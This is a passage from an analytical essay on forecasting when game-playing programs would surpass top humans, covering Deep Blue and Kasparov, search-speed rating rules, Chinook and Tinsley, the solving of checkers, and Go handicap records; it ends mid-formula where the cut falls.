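Kasparov disputed the result. He saw what looked like human judgement in some of the moves and suggested that people had intervened during the second game. IBM denied this and retired the machine without a rematch. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* he stresses that he had beaten Deep Blue the year before and that IBM then doubled the machine's processing power. He won that first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. Over the two matches Deep Blue scored 5.5 points out of 12.

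Regan's analysis of the moves shows no sign that Deep Blue improved between the matches. It rates the machine at 2915 in the match it lost and 2850 in the one it won, each with a margin of error of about 200 points. It puts Kasparov's play at 2610 and 2585, also with wide margins of error and both well below his rating. So he may have played badly against an unfamiliar kind of opponent, and a different champion might have held out longer. In 1997, Levy would say only that the evidence put Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

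Chance has a large effect on the result of a short match. If two equal players draw half their games, each wins a six-game match about 39% of the time, and about 23% of matches are tied. A machine rated 100 points below the champion, or about two years behind at the historical rate of improvement, would still win about one match in ten. A match result can therefore date when machines overtook the champion to within a few years at best, so a forecast that is off by two years is not clearly wrong.

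The date also depends on whether defeat means losing a single game or a match. In 1993, one Usenet contributor guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. He was right about the game. In 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game in Philadelphia, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Another contributor expected that no match would ever happen, because no champion would agree to one once machines were winning games. A match needs a willing champion and a sponsor, and rating trends can't predict either.

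Champions and machines remained closely matched for several years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, drew 4–4 with the commercial program Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew with two other programs in 2003, 3–3 and 2–2. Including the Deep Blue matches, machines scored 14.5 out of 30 against the two champions between 1996 and 2003. The later programs ran on much cheaper computers than Deep Blue, and nobody built a successor to it, so the record of the best machine ends in 1997.

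In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5, and in late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2. Even AI Impacts, which elsewhere dates the crossing to 2006, places it at the 1997 match on its chess trends page.

If the event to be predicted is Kramnik's defeat, the three forecasts in the table that start from 1966 still pass, with ratios of 1.3, 1.7 and 1.9. The two that start from 1979 fail, with ratios of 2.3 and 2.4, including the one that predicted the date of the Kasparov match to within about a month.

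## Predicting chess strength from search speed

The builders of chess machines mostly based their forecasts on search speed rather than the date, because speed was what they could change. They were somewhat wrong about how many rating points extra speed would add, and they badly misjudged when the machine would be ready.

### Six times the positions for 200 points

Under the usual rule, each extra ply requires searching about six times as many positions and adds about 200 rating points. The factor of six comes from alpha-beta pruning. If the program looks at the best moves first, the tree branches fully only at every second ply. As Regan explains, the average multiplier per ply then falls to about the square root of the number of legal moves, or 6.2 when there are 38 legal moves.

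Together the two figures give

points gained = 200 × log(speed-up) / log(6)

A doubling of speed is therefore worth 77 points and a tenfold increase 257.

The figure of 200 came from comparing different programs, and the ones that searched deeper were often newer and better written. To isolate the effect of depth, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who helped build the chess machine Belle, made Belle play against itself. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the design. In 1982 Thompson set up versions of Belle that searched three to eight plies and were otherwise identical. Versions one ply apart played 20 games against each other, 100 games in all. The three-ply version scored only 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a gap of 241 rating points. Over the five matches the average gain was 246 points per ply, with no sign of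 a decline at greater depth.

Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon repeated the test in 1983 with each version from four to nine plies playing every other. The 300 games showed a gain of 217 points per ply, with a slight hint that the gain shrank after six plies.

A score of 80% over 20 games has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true gap could easily have been 155 or 360 points instead of 241. Heinz calculated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to detect shrinking gains with confidence, and he found that none of the self-play experiments published before his own had measured the differences reliably. A forecaster in 1990 had good reason to believe that searching deeper helped a great deal, but the exact size of the gain was very uncertain.

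### The forecast of October 1990

Hsu and colleagues applied the rule to Deep Thought's successor. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second, and they wanted the next machine to search a billion, or 1,333 times as many. By the rule, this increase is worth 4.0 plies, or 803 rating points. Deep Thought's results since August 1988 gave it a performance rating a little over 2600, and adding 803 gives their forecast of 3400. Starting from its official rating of 2552 instead gives about 3360.

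A machine rated 3400 would have been 500 points above Kasparov, enough to score 95% against him with little need for other improvements. In the text of their article, they were more cautious. They wrote that speed alone would let the machine mount a serious challenge, and that a long list of other improvements would enable it to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

A win in mid-1992 would have come less than two years after October 1990, but the actual win took more than six and a half. The lead-time ratio is 3.8, or 3.0 if 1992 means the end of the year. The prediction clearly fails by either ratio, though this scoring is a little harsh because 1992 was the earliest date given for a win, not a best guess.

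### What Deep Blue's speed should have been worth

The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. According to Hsu, the machine's maximum speed was about a billion positions a second, the speed promised in 1990, but it sustained only 200 million. The 1990 plan was for 1,000 chips, each searching three million positions a second, with about two-thirds of their combined speed lost in coordination. The 1997 machine had about half as many chips, each chip was slower, and it lost about four-fifths of their combined speed.

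There were also two lower estimates of the value of speed. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) quote that figure in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. (Neil Thompson, the lead author, is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) The other estimate, 40 points per doubling, comes from *Speculation* (1995), a short section of a book chapter on parallel computer chess, written from the standpoint of 1990. It extrapolates Ken Thompson's results to strengths above 2500.

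This table gives the American rating that each estimate implies at three search speeds, starting from Deep Thought's rating of 2552 at 750,000 positions a second. The speeds are Deep Blue's measured average during the match, its usual quoted speed, and the billion positions a second planned in 1990.

| Points per doubling | 126 million a second | 200 million a second | 1 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
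| 77 (200 per ply) | 3120 | 3180 | 3360 |
| 60 (200 per tenfold) | 3000 | 3040 | 3180 |
| 40 | 2850 | 2870 | 2970 |

The match gives a rough check. Kasparov's international rating was about 2800, and Deep Blue's score implied a lead of 58 points, so the machine played at about 2850. That is about 2940 on the American scale, which the table uses. One standard error either way gives a range of about 2830 to 3060.

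At 200 million positions a second, the usual rule predicts a rating of roughly 3200, which is about 250 points too high, or five years of progress at the yearly rate. The 40-point estimate predicts about 2900, which is close, and the rating predicted by the 60-point estimate also falls inside the range. Six games are enough to reject the usual rule with some confidence, but not to distinguish between the two lower estimates.

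The rule predicts Deep Blue's strength well from the depth it actually reached, but badly from its speed. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected a billion positions a second to reach 14 or 15 plies in most lines. Deep Blue's full-width search in 1997 reached only about 12, though it followed forcing lines out to about 40. If 14.5 plies corresponds to a rating of 3400 and each ply adds 200 points, then 12 plies corresponds to 2900. This calculation ignores the forcing lines, which must have added some strength, so its agreement with Deep Blue's actual strength is probably partly luck.

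In 2005, Ken Thompson recalled working out in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be about as strong as the world champion. His account came after a machine had beaten the champion, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

### Why the gains shrink

An extra ply helps when it reveals something the shallower search missed, such as a lost piece. A program that already searches ten plies ahead misses less. Once both players avoid gross errors, more games also end in draws, which limits the better player's winning margin.

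Heinz ran the first self-play test large enough to show this. It consisted of 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, with search depths one ply apart.

| Depths compared | 6 v 5 | 7 v 6 | 8 v 7 | 9 v 8 | 10 v 9 | 11 v 10 | 12 v 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 159 | 169 | 137 | 118 | 112 | 101 | 84 |
| Games drawn | 31% | 36% | 40% | 45% | 48% | 51% | 52% |

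The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but more of its wins became draws as depth increased. Over the last four steps, the gain averaged 104 points per ply, which is 40 points per doubling if each ply takes six times the work. Fritz skipped many unpromising lines, so it probably needed less than six times the work, which would make the figure somewhat higher but still much nearer to 40 than to 77.

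Heinz published in 2000, so nobody could have used his result to forecast the match. The earlier evidence was mixed. In 1990 Hans Berliner's team played 1,056 games between versions of their machine Hitech and of Lotech, the same program with much of its chess knowledge removed. Hitech gained 195 points per ply and Lotech 232, and the gains may have started to shrink from six plies on. A program with less chess knowledge may gain more from searching deeper, but 16 games per match is too few to be sure. In 1997 Andreas Junghanns and colleagues, using a different program, found gains that seemed to grow after six plies. They argued that self-play was hiding the decline in gains because programs still made so many mistakes and the games were so long.

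There is also evidence that very deep search keeps mattering. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies, and from the ninth ply on it still changed its choice of move 15% to 17% of the time with each new ply. The test doesn't show how much better the new moves were, since a program can keep switching between two nearly equal moves.

Self-play also probably overstates the gain from deeper search against other opponents. Two copies of a program evaluate positions the same way, so the deeper copy finds nearly everything the shallower one does and a little more. Unlike a human opponent, the shallower copy has no other strengths to offset the extra ply. Heinz cites Berliner's 1990 paper for doubts about how large self-play differences really are.

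The ratings that the two leading machines of 1990 earned against humans give a rough check on the self-play estimates. Hitech searched 120,000 positions a second and Deep Thought 750,000, enough for Deep Thought to search almost exactly one ply deeper. Deep Thought's builders thought its evaluation function was no worse than Hitech's, and perhaps no better. Hitech was rated 2413 and Deep Thought 2552, a gap of 139 points, which is well below every self-play estimate available at the time for one extra ply. One pair of machines is weak evidence, and part of even this gap may be due to Deep Thought's method of searching forcing lines further.

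Gains must stop if a program ever plays perfectly. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw with best play, so above about 4000 a program could not beat any opponent by calculating further. He co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, but the 4000 is his guess, and much of his article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions. The number also depends on the rating scale, and one computer list already puts Stockfish 19 at 3905. Whatever its exact value, the ceiling was far above the level that mattered in the 1990s.

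### Why the machine came five years late

The forecast missed its date mainly because IBM had not built the billion-position machine by 1992, not because of the overestimate of its strength. Even on the 40-point estimate, the machine would have been rated about 2970, 70 points above the 2900 that Hsu and colleagues used for Kasparov, making it a slight favourite.

The builders had good reason to expect quick progress. They prepared their first machine, ChipTest, for its first tournament in seven weeks, with parts worth no more than $1,000. Deep Thought began with about $5,000 in seed money. But Deep Blue's chip took three years to design. Deep Thought II served as an interim machine from 1992 to 1995, and Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996.

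More speed did not always mean better play, either. In October 1989 an experimental six-processor Deep Thought played a two-game exhibition against Kasparov. It searched more than two million positions a second, nearly three times its usual speed, and he beat it easily. Software defects then forced the team back to two processors for a game against Karpov in February 1990, which the machine lost after blundering in a drawn position.

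After Deep Blue lost the 1996 match, its designers put chess knowledge ahead of speed. The score had been level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu compares this with 1984, when David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 although the two were of similar strength. The team decided to fit as much chess knowledge as possible onto the revised chip and to make its evaluation of positions adjustable between games. Hsu writes that further work on the software could have made the 1997 machine two to four times faster, and that a buyer willing to pay could have had one more than a hundred times faster with the same chips. At 40 rating points per doubling of speed, a hundredfold increase is worth about 270 points. Deep Blue's speed in 1997 therefore depended largely on decisions about money and effort, which nobody could have predicted from the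 trend in processor speeds.

*Speculation* shows the same weakness. It assumes that chess chips will double in speed every year for five years, multiplies the result by 250 for running about a thousand of them together, and concludes that a machine searching 3.75 billion positions a second, rated near 3000, could exist within five years. The rating was a good guess for the Deep Blue that played seven years later, in 1997, but the predicted speed was about 19 times what that machine sustained. The section also warns against overconfidence, recalling the computer scientists who had lost bets to Levy.

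A forecaster who knew nothing of IBM's plans could have assumed steady growth in speed. In mid-1990, Deep Thought was 348 points below Kasparov's rating of 2900. This table shows the speed needed under each estimate and when a machine would reach it, with the lead-time ratio for the 1997 match in brackets.

| Points per doubling | Speed needed per second | Speed doubles every year | Speed doubles every 18 months |
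|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 17 million | 1995.0 (1.5) | 1997.2 (1.0) |
| 60 | 41 million | 1996.3 (1.2) | 1999.2 (0.8) |
| 40 | 310 million | 1999.2 (0.8) | 2003.5 (0.5) |

All six forecasts pass, the last one narrowly. One gives almost exactly 1997 because it overestimates the points gained from each doubling of speed and underestimates how fast speed grew, and the two errors cancel. The best machine's speed doubled every ten or eleven months between 1990 and 1997 because IBM paid for hundreds of chips.

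The predicted dates span eight and a half years, while the two forecasts made in 1990 from the full and the short rating records differed by only two years. Splitting the forecast into rating points and search speed adds a second uncertain number. This seems to add more error than it removes, unless the forecaster knows something definite about a project.

### Computing power in chess and Go since then

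Thompson and colleagues measured the relationship over a much longer period by fitting a line to the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, with a standard error of 16. This is 73 points per doubling, close to the old rule of thumb. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

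That percentage is easy to misread because computing power and programming both improved over time, so a line fitted to one also picks up much of the effect of the other. Programs improved by 37.6 points a year over the period while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At the fitted rate, that growth is worth 34 points, which would leave only about four points a year for better programming. But Hitech gained 53 points a year from 1985 to 1990 without faster hardware. The paper argues that more computing does cause better play, because engineers have tested this directly and owners keep paying for it. Self-play also supports this, but does not settle how much of the improvement came from computing power.

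The line also leaves a typical error of 180 points for a single program, almost five years of average progress. (The paper dates Deep Blue's victory to 1996, the year it lost, but a slip of one year hardly affects a line spanning six decades.)

The Go analysis used 104 results from 1990 onwards and converted ranks and handicaps into Elo points. The slope was nearly the same as for chess, at 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation. The typical error was 396 points, so programs with similar hardware often differed greatly in strength. Go programs gained 84 points a year on average, so this error, as in chess, equals almost five years of progress. Even a forecaster who knew the slope in advance and the exact hardware of a coming program could have predicted its strength only to within several hundred points.

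### A modern program on an old computer

A more direct way to separate the effects of programming and hardware is to run a modern program at the speed of an old machine. In 2021 the forum user hippke did this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish 8, a 2016 program rated 3302 when it searched 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played it against a copy with half the thinking time, repeated this for twelve halvings, and added up the rating losses.

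The first halving of the number of positions searched per move lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points, and the last lowered it by 335. The individual figures are noisy, because matches at the top of the range had 100 games each, which gives a standard error of about 20 points even when most games are drawn. But the loss clearly grows as the search shrinks, from about 30 points per halving near three million positions per move to 200 to 300 near ten thousand. The size of the loss also depends on the program. In a similar test of an older program, Houdini 3, the gain per doubling fell below 70 points only beyond four million positions per move, compared with about one million for Stockfish.

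Stockfish would reach a rating of 2850 by searching about 83,000 positions per move. Deep Blue searched tens of billions per move to play at about that level. The comparison is rough, because Stockfish's rating of 3302 comes from games between computers and doesn't translate exactly into human ratings. But even an error of 300 points would change the number of positions Stockfish needs by a factor of about ten, and Deep Blue searched several hundred thousand times as many.

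In an earlier post, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 486 computer of 1994. The 2021 post, which measures old processors more directly, moves this date to about 1997. The PC programs that actually existed reached that level in about 2006, and the post puts the advantage of modern programming at ten years at most. Its figures fit 1994 at least as well as 1997, since a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 is listed as searching 6,200 positions a second and would need only 13 seconds to search 83,000. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

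Faster hardware helped to produce better chess programs as well as to run them. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of quick games, which takes far more computing than anyone had on a desk in 1994. Somebody in the mid-1990s therefore couldn't necessarily have beaten Kasparov with a home computer. A 1990 forecast that counted only positions per second left out improvements in the programs.

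## Checkers, a short record and an unfinished match

By 1990 chess had a rating record going back 24 years. Checkers had almost no record to extend. Hardly anyone worked on checkers programs between the 1960s and 1989, mainly because of one game.

### Samuel's win and the quiet years

Arthur Samuel of IBM began writing a checkers program in the early 1950s. It searched ahead much as chess programs do, and it was one of the earliest programs to learn, adjusting its evaluation of positions from experience. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players, though he had never reached master level. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account of the game from *One Jump Ahead* (1997) by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project. Chinook's analysis shows that the game was a draw until Nealey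 made the elementary mistake of giving up the last man guarding his back row. Samuel's program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to save the game.

Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1965 or 1966 (Schaeffer's own accounts differ) the program lost all eight games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing each other for the world title. These defeats got much less attention than the program's earlier win over Nealey. In the late 1970s magazine articles still described computers as unbeatable at checkers, and researchers had moved on to chess. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's research council in 1992 why it had turned down his funding request, the official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

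The only serious effort in between came from Duke University. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996), Duke's program beat the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in a game in May 1977 but lost their friendly match with one win, two losses and two draws. The team accepted a $5,000 challenge to play Marion Tinsley, the world champion, but then decided not to play. In 1980 the team thought the program was about the tenth strongest player in the world.

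A forecaster at the end of 1985 therefore had two usable results and no rating for either program. Samuel's program scored 2.5 out of 6 in the postal match, which puts it about 58 points below Nealey. Duke's scored 2 out of 5, about 70 points below Lowder. To draw a line through these results, the forecaster had to guess both men's ratings. If Nealey was 2100, Lowder 2500 and Tinsley 2700, the line rises 28 points a year and reaches Tinsley's rating in 1987, more than seven years before Chinook took the title, and the lead-time ratio is about 8. If Lowder was 2400 instead, the line reaches Tinsley's rating in 1995 and the ratio is 0.9.

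A careful forecaster in 1985 would have declined to give a date. Changing the guessed rating of one player by 100 points is enough to turn a useless forecast into a nearly perfect one, and the guesses rely on rating lists from the 1990s, which nobody had yet.

### Chinook against Tinsley

Work on Chinook began in 1989, and in 1990 it finished second to Tinsley in the US Open without losing a game, which earned it a title match. The governing bodies refused to let a machine play for the human title, so Tinsley resigned the title to play Chinook. The governing bodies then created a separate man-machine championship.

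Tinsley lost so few games that his strength is hard to measure. Schaeffer's papers give him either three or five losses over the previous four decades. The best available evidence of the gap between him and Chinook is their results against each other, converted into rating points with the Elo formula.

| Games against Tinsley | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws | Chinook's implied rating | Minimum search depth |
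|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition, December 1990 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 25 points below | 15 plies |
| Title match, August 1992 | 2 | 4 | 33 | 18 points below | 19 plies |
| Title match, August 1994 | 0 | 0 | 6 | level | about 21 plies |

The gaps look small mainly because so many games were drawn. Even a player who had won all six decisive games of the 1992 match would lead by only 54 points. In December 1990 Chinook won no games, yet the formula put it only 25 points behind. The standard error on each of the first two gaps is more than 20 points, so the apparent improvement from 25 to 18 could easily be due to chance. With draws this common, it would take about 230 games to confirm an 18-point gap at two standard errors.

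A forecaster at the end of 1990 had only the exhibition result for Chinook and would have had to use Duke's program as the second data point. With the guessed ratings above, Chinook would catch Tinsley around the end of 1991 if Lowder was 2400, or in spring 1992 if he was 2500. The ratios are 3.9 and 2.7, and both forecasts fail. Schaeffer's own judgement was better. After the exhibition, he wrote in *Checkers* that his team remained "pessimistic about defeating Tinsley", although most experts expected the human chess champion to lose before the end of the decade.

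By the end of 1992 a forecaster could draw a line through the two results against Tinsley. It closes the gap late in 1996, and against the date of the 1994 title its ratio is 0.42, a failure. Small changes to the record move the date by years:

- In game 18 of the 1992 match Chinook froze, and its team had to resign a drawn position. If that game counts as a draw, the gap in 1992 shrinks to 9 points and the forecast moves to summer 1993, a ratio of 2.8.
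- The exhibition score also differs between sources. Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1992), in *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program*, give 7.5–6.5, which fits the 14 games in the table. Schaeffer's earlier paper gives 8.5–7.5. That score moves the forecast to 2000, a ratio of 0.22.

All three dates fail, and they span nearly seven years.

In *Man Versus Machine*, his report on the 1992 match, Schaeffer writes that he had predicted a 4–0 or 5–1 win for Tinsley and privately feared worse. A month before the match, the program had lost to Don Lafferty, probably the second-best human player, in a match of their own. That loss and another at the US Open a week before the title match exposed an old error in the program, and Schaeffer thought the title match would have been "no contest" if his team had not found it. A bug fix like this can change a program's strength within days,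 and no trend line would predict it.

Search depth is no better as a record. It grew by about two and a half plies a year between 1991 and 1992, but nobody knew what depth would match Tinsley. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) credited him with seeing 30 moves ahead, which the trend reaches in 1997. Chinook's team found that he had correctly judged positions whose solutions took more than 60 plies, a depth the trend reaches in 2009.

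Searching deeper also helped less and less. In the one game Chinook lost in the 1990 exhibition, Tinsley saw after the program's tenth move that he was winning, but Chinook's search did not find the problem until 34 plies later. In 1993 Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues argued from such cases, in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, that deeper search eventually improves play too little to justify the extra computation, and that checkers was close to that point. The computer used in 1994 was ten times as powerful as the one used in 1992, which let Chinook search about two plies deeper. That is roughly the gain expected with alpha-beta pruning in a game with about ten legal moves per position, since each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 3.2.

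### Whether the 1994 title can confirm a forecast

The title changed hands on 18 August 1994 because Tinsley was ill. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. The date of the title change therefore depended on his health, and nobody could have predicted it from records of playing strength.

The six games played, all draws, are almost no evidence of who was stronger. If neither player had improved since 1992 and 85% of their games were still draws, they would have drawn six in a row 37% of the time. Evenly matched players with the same share of draws would have done so just as often. Even a full 40-game match would probably not have shown who was stronger, because its standard error would have been about 22 rating points.

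Chinook's results against other opponents suggest that it had improved a great deal. It lost 7 of its 99 tournament and match games in 1992. Writing in the mid-1990s, Schaeffer and Lake counted only one loss in its last 242 games against the world's strongest players. Chinook also kept the title. After Tinsley withdrew, it drew a replacement match against Lafferty in Boston, with one win each and 18 draws. In January 1995 it beat him with one win and 31 draws.

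Chinook's two matches with Lafferty show how poorly ratings describe the top of checkers. Chinook scored 26.5 out of 52, which implies a lead of about 7 rating points, with a standard error of about 12. On the American federation's list in early 1996, it was 87 points ahead of him. Ratings also count games against weaker players, and Chinook won more of those because it could set traps in drawn positions. A forecaster using the list would get a different date for when Chinook overtook the best humans than one using matches between the best players.

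The threshold had also changed by then. With Tinsley dead, the best human on the list was Ron King, against whom Chinook had seven wins, nine draws and no losses. By 1996 Chinook was clearly better than any living player, but this was partly because Tinsley had died. A forecast of when a program would become the best in the world could be checked against a reasonably clear date, 1995 or 1996, but no such date exists for surpassing Tinsley. The 1994 title can't be used to test either forecast.

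### The growth of the endgame databases

Chinook had one record that did not depend on opponents. Its endgame databases gave the exact result, with perfect play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The team built them backwards, working out every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on, since each capture leads to a position with fewer pieces whose result is already known.

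| Year completed | Largest number of pieces | Total positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 4 | 7 million |
| 1990 | 6 | 2.7 billion |
| 1992 | 7 | 37 billion |
| 1994–1996 | 8 | 444 billion |
| 2005 | 10 | 39 trillion |

The totals come from the position counts in Schaeffer and Lake. They are worth checking, because the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* page lists 2.5 million positions for the six-piece databases, a figure that should be in billions. The page also dates the eight-piece databases to 1994, while the team's later account gives 1996.

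This record is much steadier than match results. It never falls, anyone can recompute it, and luck in a match does not affect it. The databases also helped Chinook play. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and the search soon reaches positions with known results. At the 1990 US Open, Chinook announced a draw by its tenth move in eight of its 32 games.

But database size does not measure playing strength, and no number of pieces corresponds to beating Tinsley. The obvious threshold is 24 pieces, the number at the start of a game, because databases that large would contain the result of every position. Extending the record to 24 pieces predicts when checkers will be solved, not when a program will beat the champion.

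### The 2007 proof as a second event

In July 2007, *Checkers Is Solved*, by Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, announced a proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. This is a much cleaner event than the 1994 title because it has an exact date and did not depend on anyone's health. The proof combined the ten-piece databases with a search forward from the start of the game. For the side trying to draw, the search needed only one good move in each position, but for the opponent it had to cover every move that might win. This reduced the work to about 10^14 positions, out of 5 × 10^20 in the whole game.

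A forecaster can extend the databases either by the number of pieces or by the number of positions. For positions, the natural choice is a straight line through the logarithm, because each extra piece multiplies the total several times over. These are the results for a cutoff at the end of each year:

| Cutoff | Record extended | Forecast | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Pieces | mid-1999 | 1.9 |
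| 1990 | Positions | late 1994 | 4.2 |
| 1992 | Pieces | mid-2010 | 0.83 |
| 1992 | Positions | early 2001 | 1.8 |

Three of the four forecasts pass, and the 1992 forecast based on pieces misses by only three years. A 1985 cutoff gives no forecast because the databases did not exist yet.

The forecast date was nearly right mostly by luck, because two errors cancelled. The databases grew far more slowly than the 1992 trend line predicted, and the proof needed databases of far fewer than 24 pieces. The ratio alone therefore makes the method look more accurate than it was. The line predicted databases of 19 pieces by 2005, when the team had reached ten. Work had stopped between 1996 and 2001 because the problem was too hard for the computers of the time. When it resumed, the team recomputed the eight-piece databases in a month, after needing seven years the first time.

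Schaeffer's own forecast was about as good. In December 1992 Sports Illustrated reported his view that "within the decade" the computer would know the result before the game began. The forecast passes with a ratio of 1.5 if he meant within ten years, but narrowly fails with a ratio of 2.1 if he meant by the end of the 1990s.

Richard Bellman, the mathematician who invented dynamic programming, made a much worse forecast. In *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, submitted in December 1964, he predicted that "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game". The proof took 42.6 years, 4.3 times as long as he predicted.

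Bellman's reasoning was better than his predicted date. In the full paper, reprinted in Haworth's *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (2020), he proposed sorting positions by the number of men on the board and working backwards from simple ones, which is essentially how the Chinook team later built its databases. To make the problem smaller, he assumed that a program could recognise the result as soon as five or more kings were on the board. He admitted that this assumption would fail for some positions and expected bigger computers to make it unnecessary.

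Bellman didn't estimate how much computing the whole game would take, though a rough estimate was possible. The IBM 7094 that ran Samuel's program could do 15 million additions a minute. Schaeffer and Lake put the number of positions that could arise in reasonable play at just under 10^18. Even at one addition per position, the 7094 would have needed about 127,000 years to go through them. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a machine ten years later would still have needed more than 1,200 years. Bellman's shortcut would have reduced the number of positions, but to finish within a year on the later machine, it would have had to reduce them more than a thousandfold.

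By the same arithmetic, at that rate of doubling, a computer would be fast enough to go through all the positions in a year by about 1990 if each position took one operation, or by about 2005 if each took a thousand. Both dates pass, with ratios of 1.7 and 1.1. The second is close partly by accident, because the actual proof skipped nearly all of those positions and the 18-month doubling time is easier to choose now than it was in 1964.

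Bellman's ratio would be worse if "completely decidable" meant knowing the result of every position. "Checkers Is Solved" (2007) gives a strategy that never loses from the starting position, and describes a solution for every position as unlikely to come soon.

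## Extending Go ranks and handicaps

Go has a longer public record than checkers, but most of it consists of scattered handicap games. Nick Wedd collected them at computer-go.info, which lists publicised games between leading programs and human players from 1986 to 2017. The handicap fell from 29 stones in a 1998 game to none when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. The human players included a ten-year-old at a 13-stone handicap and a former champion at four stones, so a forecaster has to put these games on a common scale before extending the record.

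### Converting games into a gap in stones

Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts professional ranks to amateur ones, using the traditional spacing of three professional ranks to a stone. It equates a 1 dan professional with an amateur of 6⅓ dan and a 9 dan professional with an amateur of 9 dan. It counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½, because the first stone only gives the weaker player the first move.

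The threshold is an even game against a 9 dan professional, which corresponds to 9 dan on the amateur scale. In March 2012 the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. By Wedd's rules Zen played at 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan or better, so it was at most 3.5 stones short of the threshold.

The best games from the 1990s come from the Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which ran a yearly tournament for programs until 2000. Each year's winner played three trainee professionals, usually in their early teens and about as strong as a 6 dan amateur. The foundation offered a prize at each of a series of handicaps for the first program to win most of its games. The prizes rose to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (about US$1.3 million) for an even match, but no program won a prize at a handicap below 11 stones.

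The table shows how close programs came in each year. The rows up to 2000 use the Ing prizes, and the later rows use the best single win over a professional.

| Year | Result | Stones short of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath won all three games at 17 stones | 19.5 |
| 1995 | HandTalk won two of three at 13 | 15.5 |
| 1997 | HandTalk won two of three at 11 | 13.5 |
| 2000 | Wulu lost all three at 9, so the record stood | 13.5 |
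| 2008 | Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba (4 dan) at 7 | 8.2 |
| 2009 | MoGo won one of four against Chun-Hsun Chou (9 dan) at 7 | 6.5 |
| 2010 | Zen beat Ping-Chiang Chou (4 dan) at 6 | 7.2 |
| 2011 | Zen beat Kozo Hayashi (6 dan) at 5 | 5.5 |
| 2012 | Zen beat Masaki Takemiya (9 dan) at 4 | 3.5 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida (9 dan) at 4 | 3.5 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda (9 dan) at 4 | 3.5 |
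| 2015 | DolBaram beat Chikun Cho (9 dan) at 4 | 3.5 |

A handicap win shows only a minimum strength. In August 2008 MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8 dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap, which converts to barely 1 dan. Kim estimated MoGo's strength at 2 to 3 dan, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

Humans who know a program can do far better against it. In the extreme case, in 1998, Martin Müller, a 5 dan amateur who wrote Go programs himself, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won, which puts the program at about 24 kyu. Three years later the same program beat a Korean trainee with 15 stones, which converts to about 9 kyu. Wedd leaves handicaps of 18 stones or more out of his graph. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) starts its history with the 29-stone game, and a line from that game through Zen's win over Takemiya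 reaches a handicap of zero in spring 2014, two years too early.

The threshold is uncertain too. A graph in the forum thread *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?* shows that Japanese professionals of the same dan rank differed very widely in rating. Takemiya and Ishida had won their main titles in the 1970s and 1980s, so the best active players were probably further ahead of the programs than the table suggests.

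### How Monte Carlo tree search changed the slope

Monte Carlo tree search, which reached Go in 2006, does without an evaluation function, which nobody had managed to write well for Go. The program plays a game from the current position to the end with partly random moves, then counts who won, which is easy on a full board. It repeats this thousands of times and steers each new game towards the move with the highest value of

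w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

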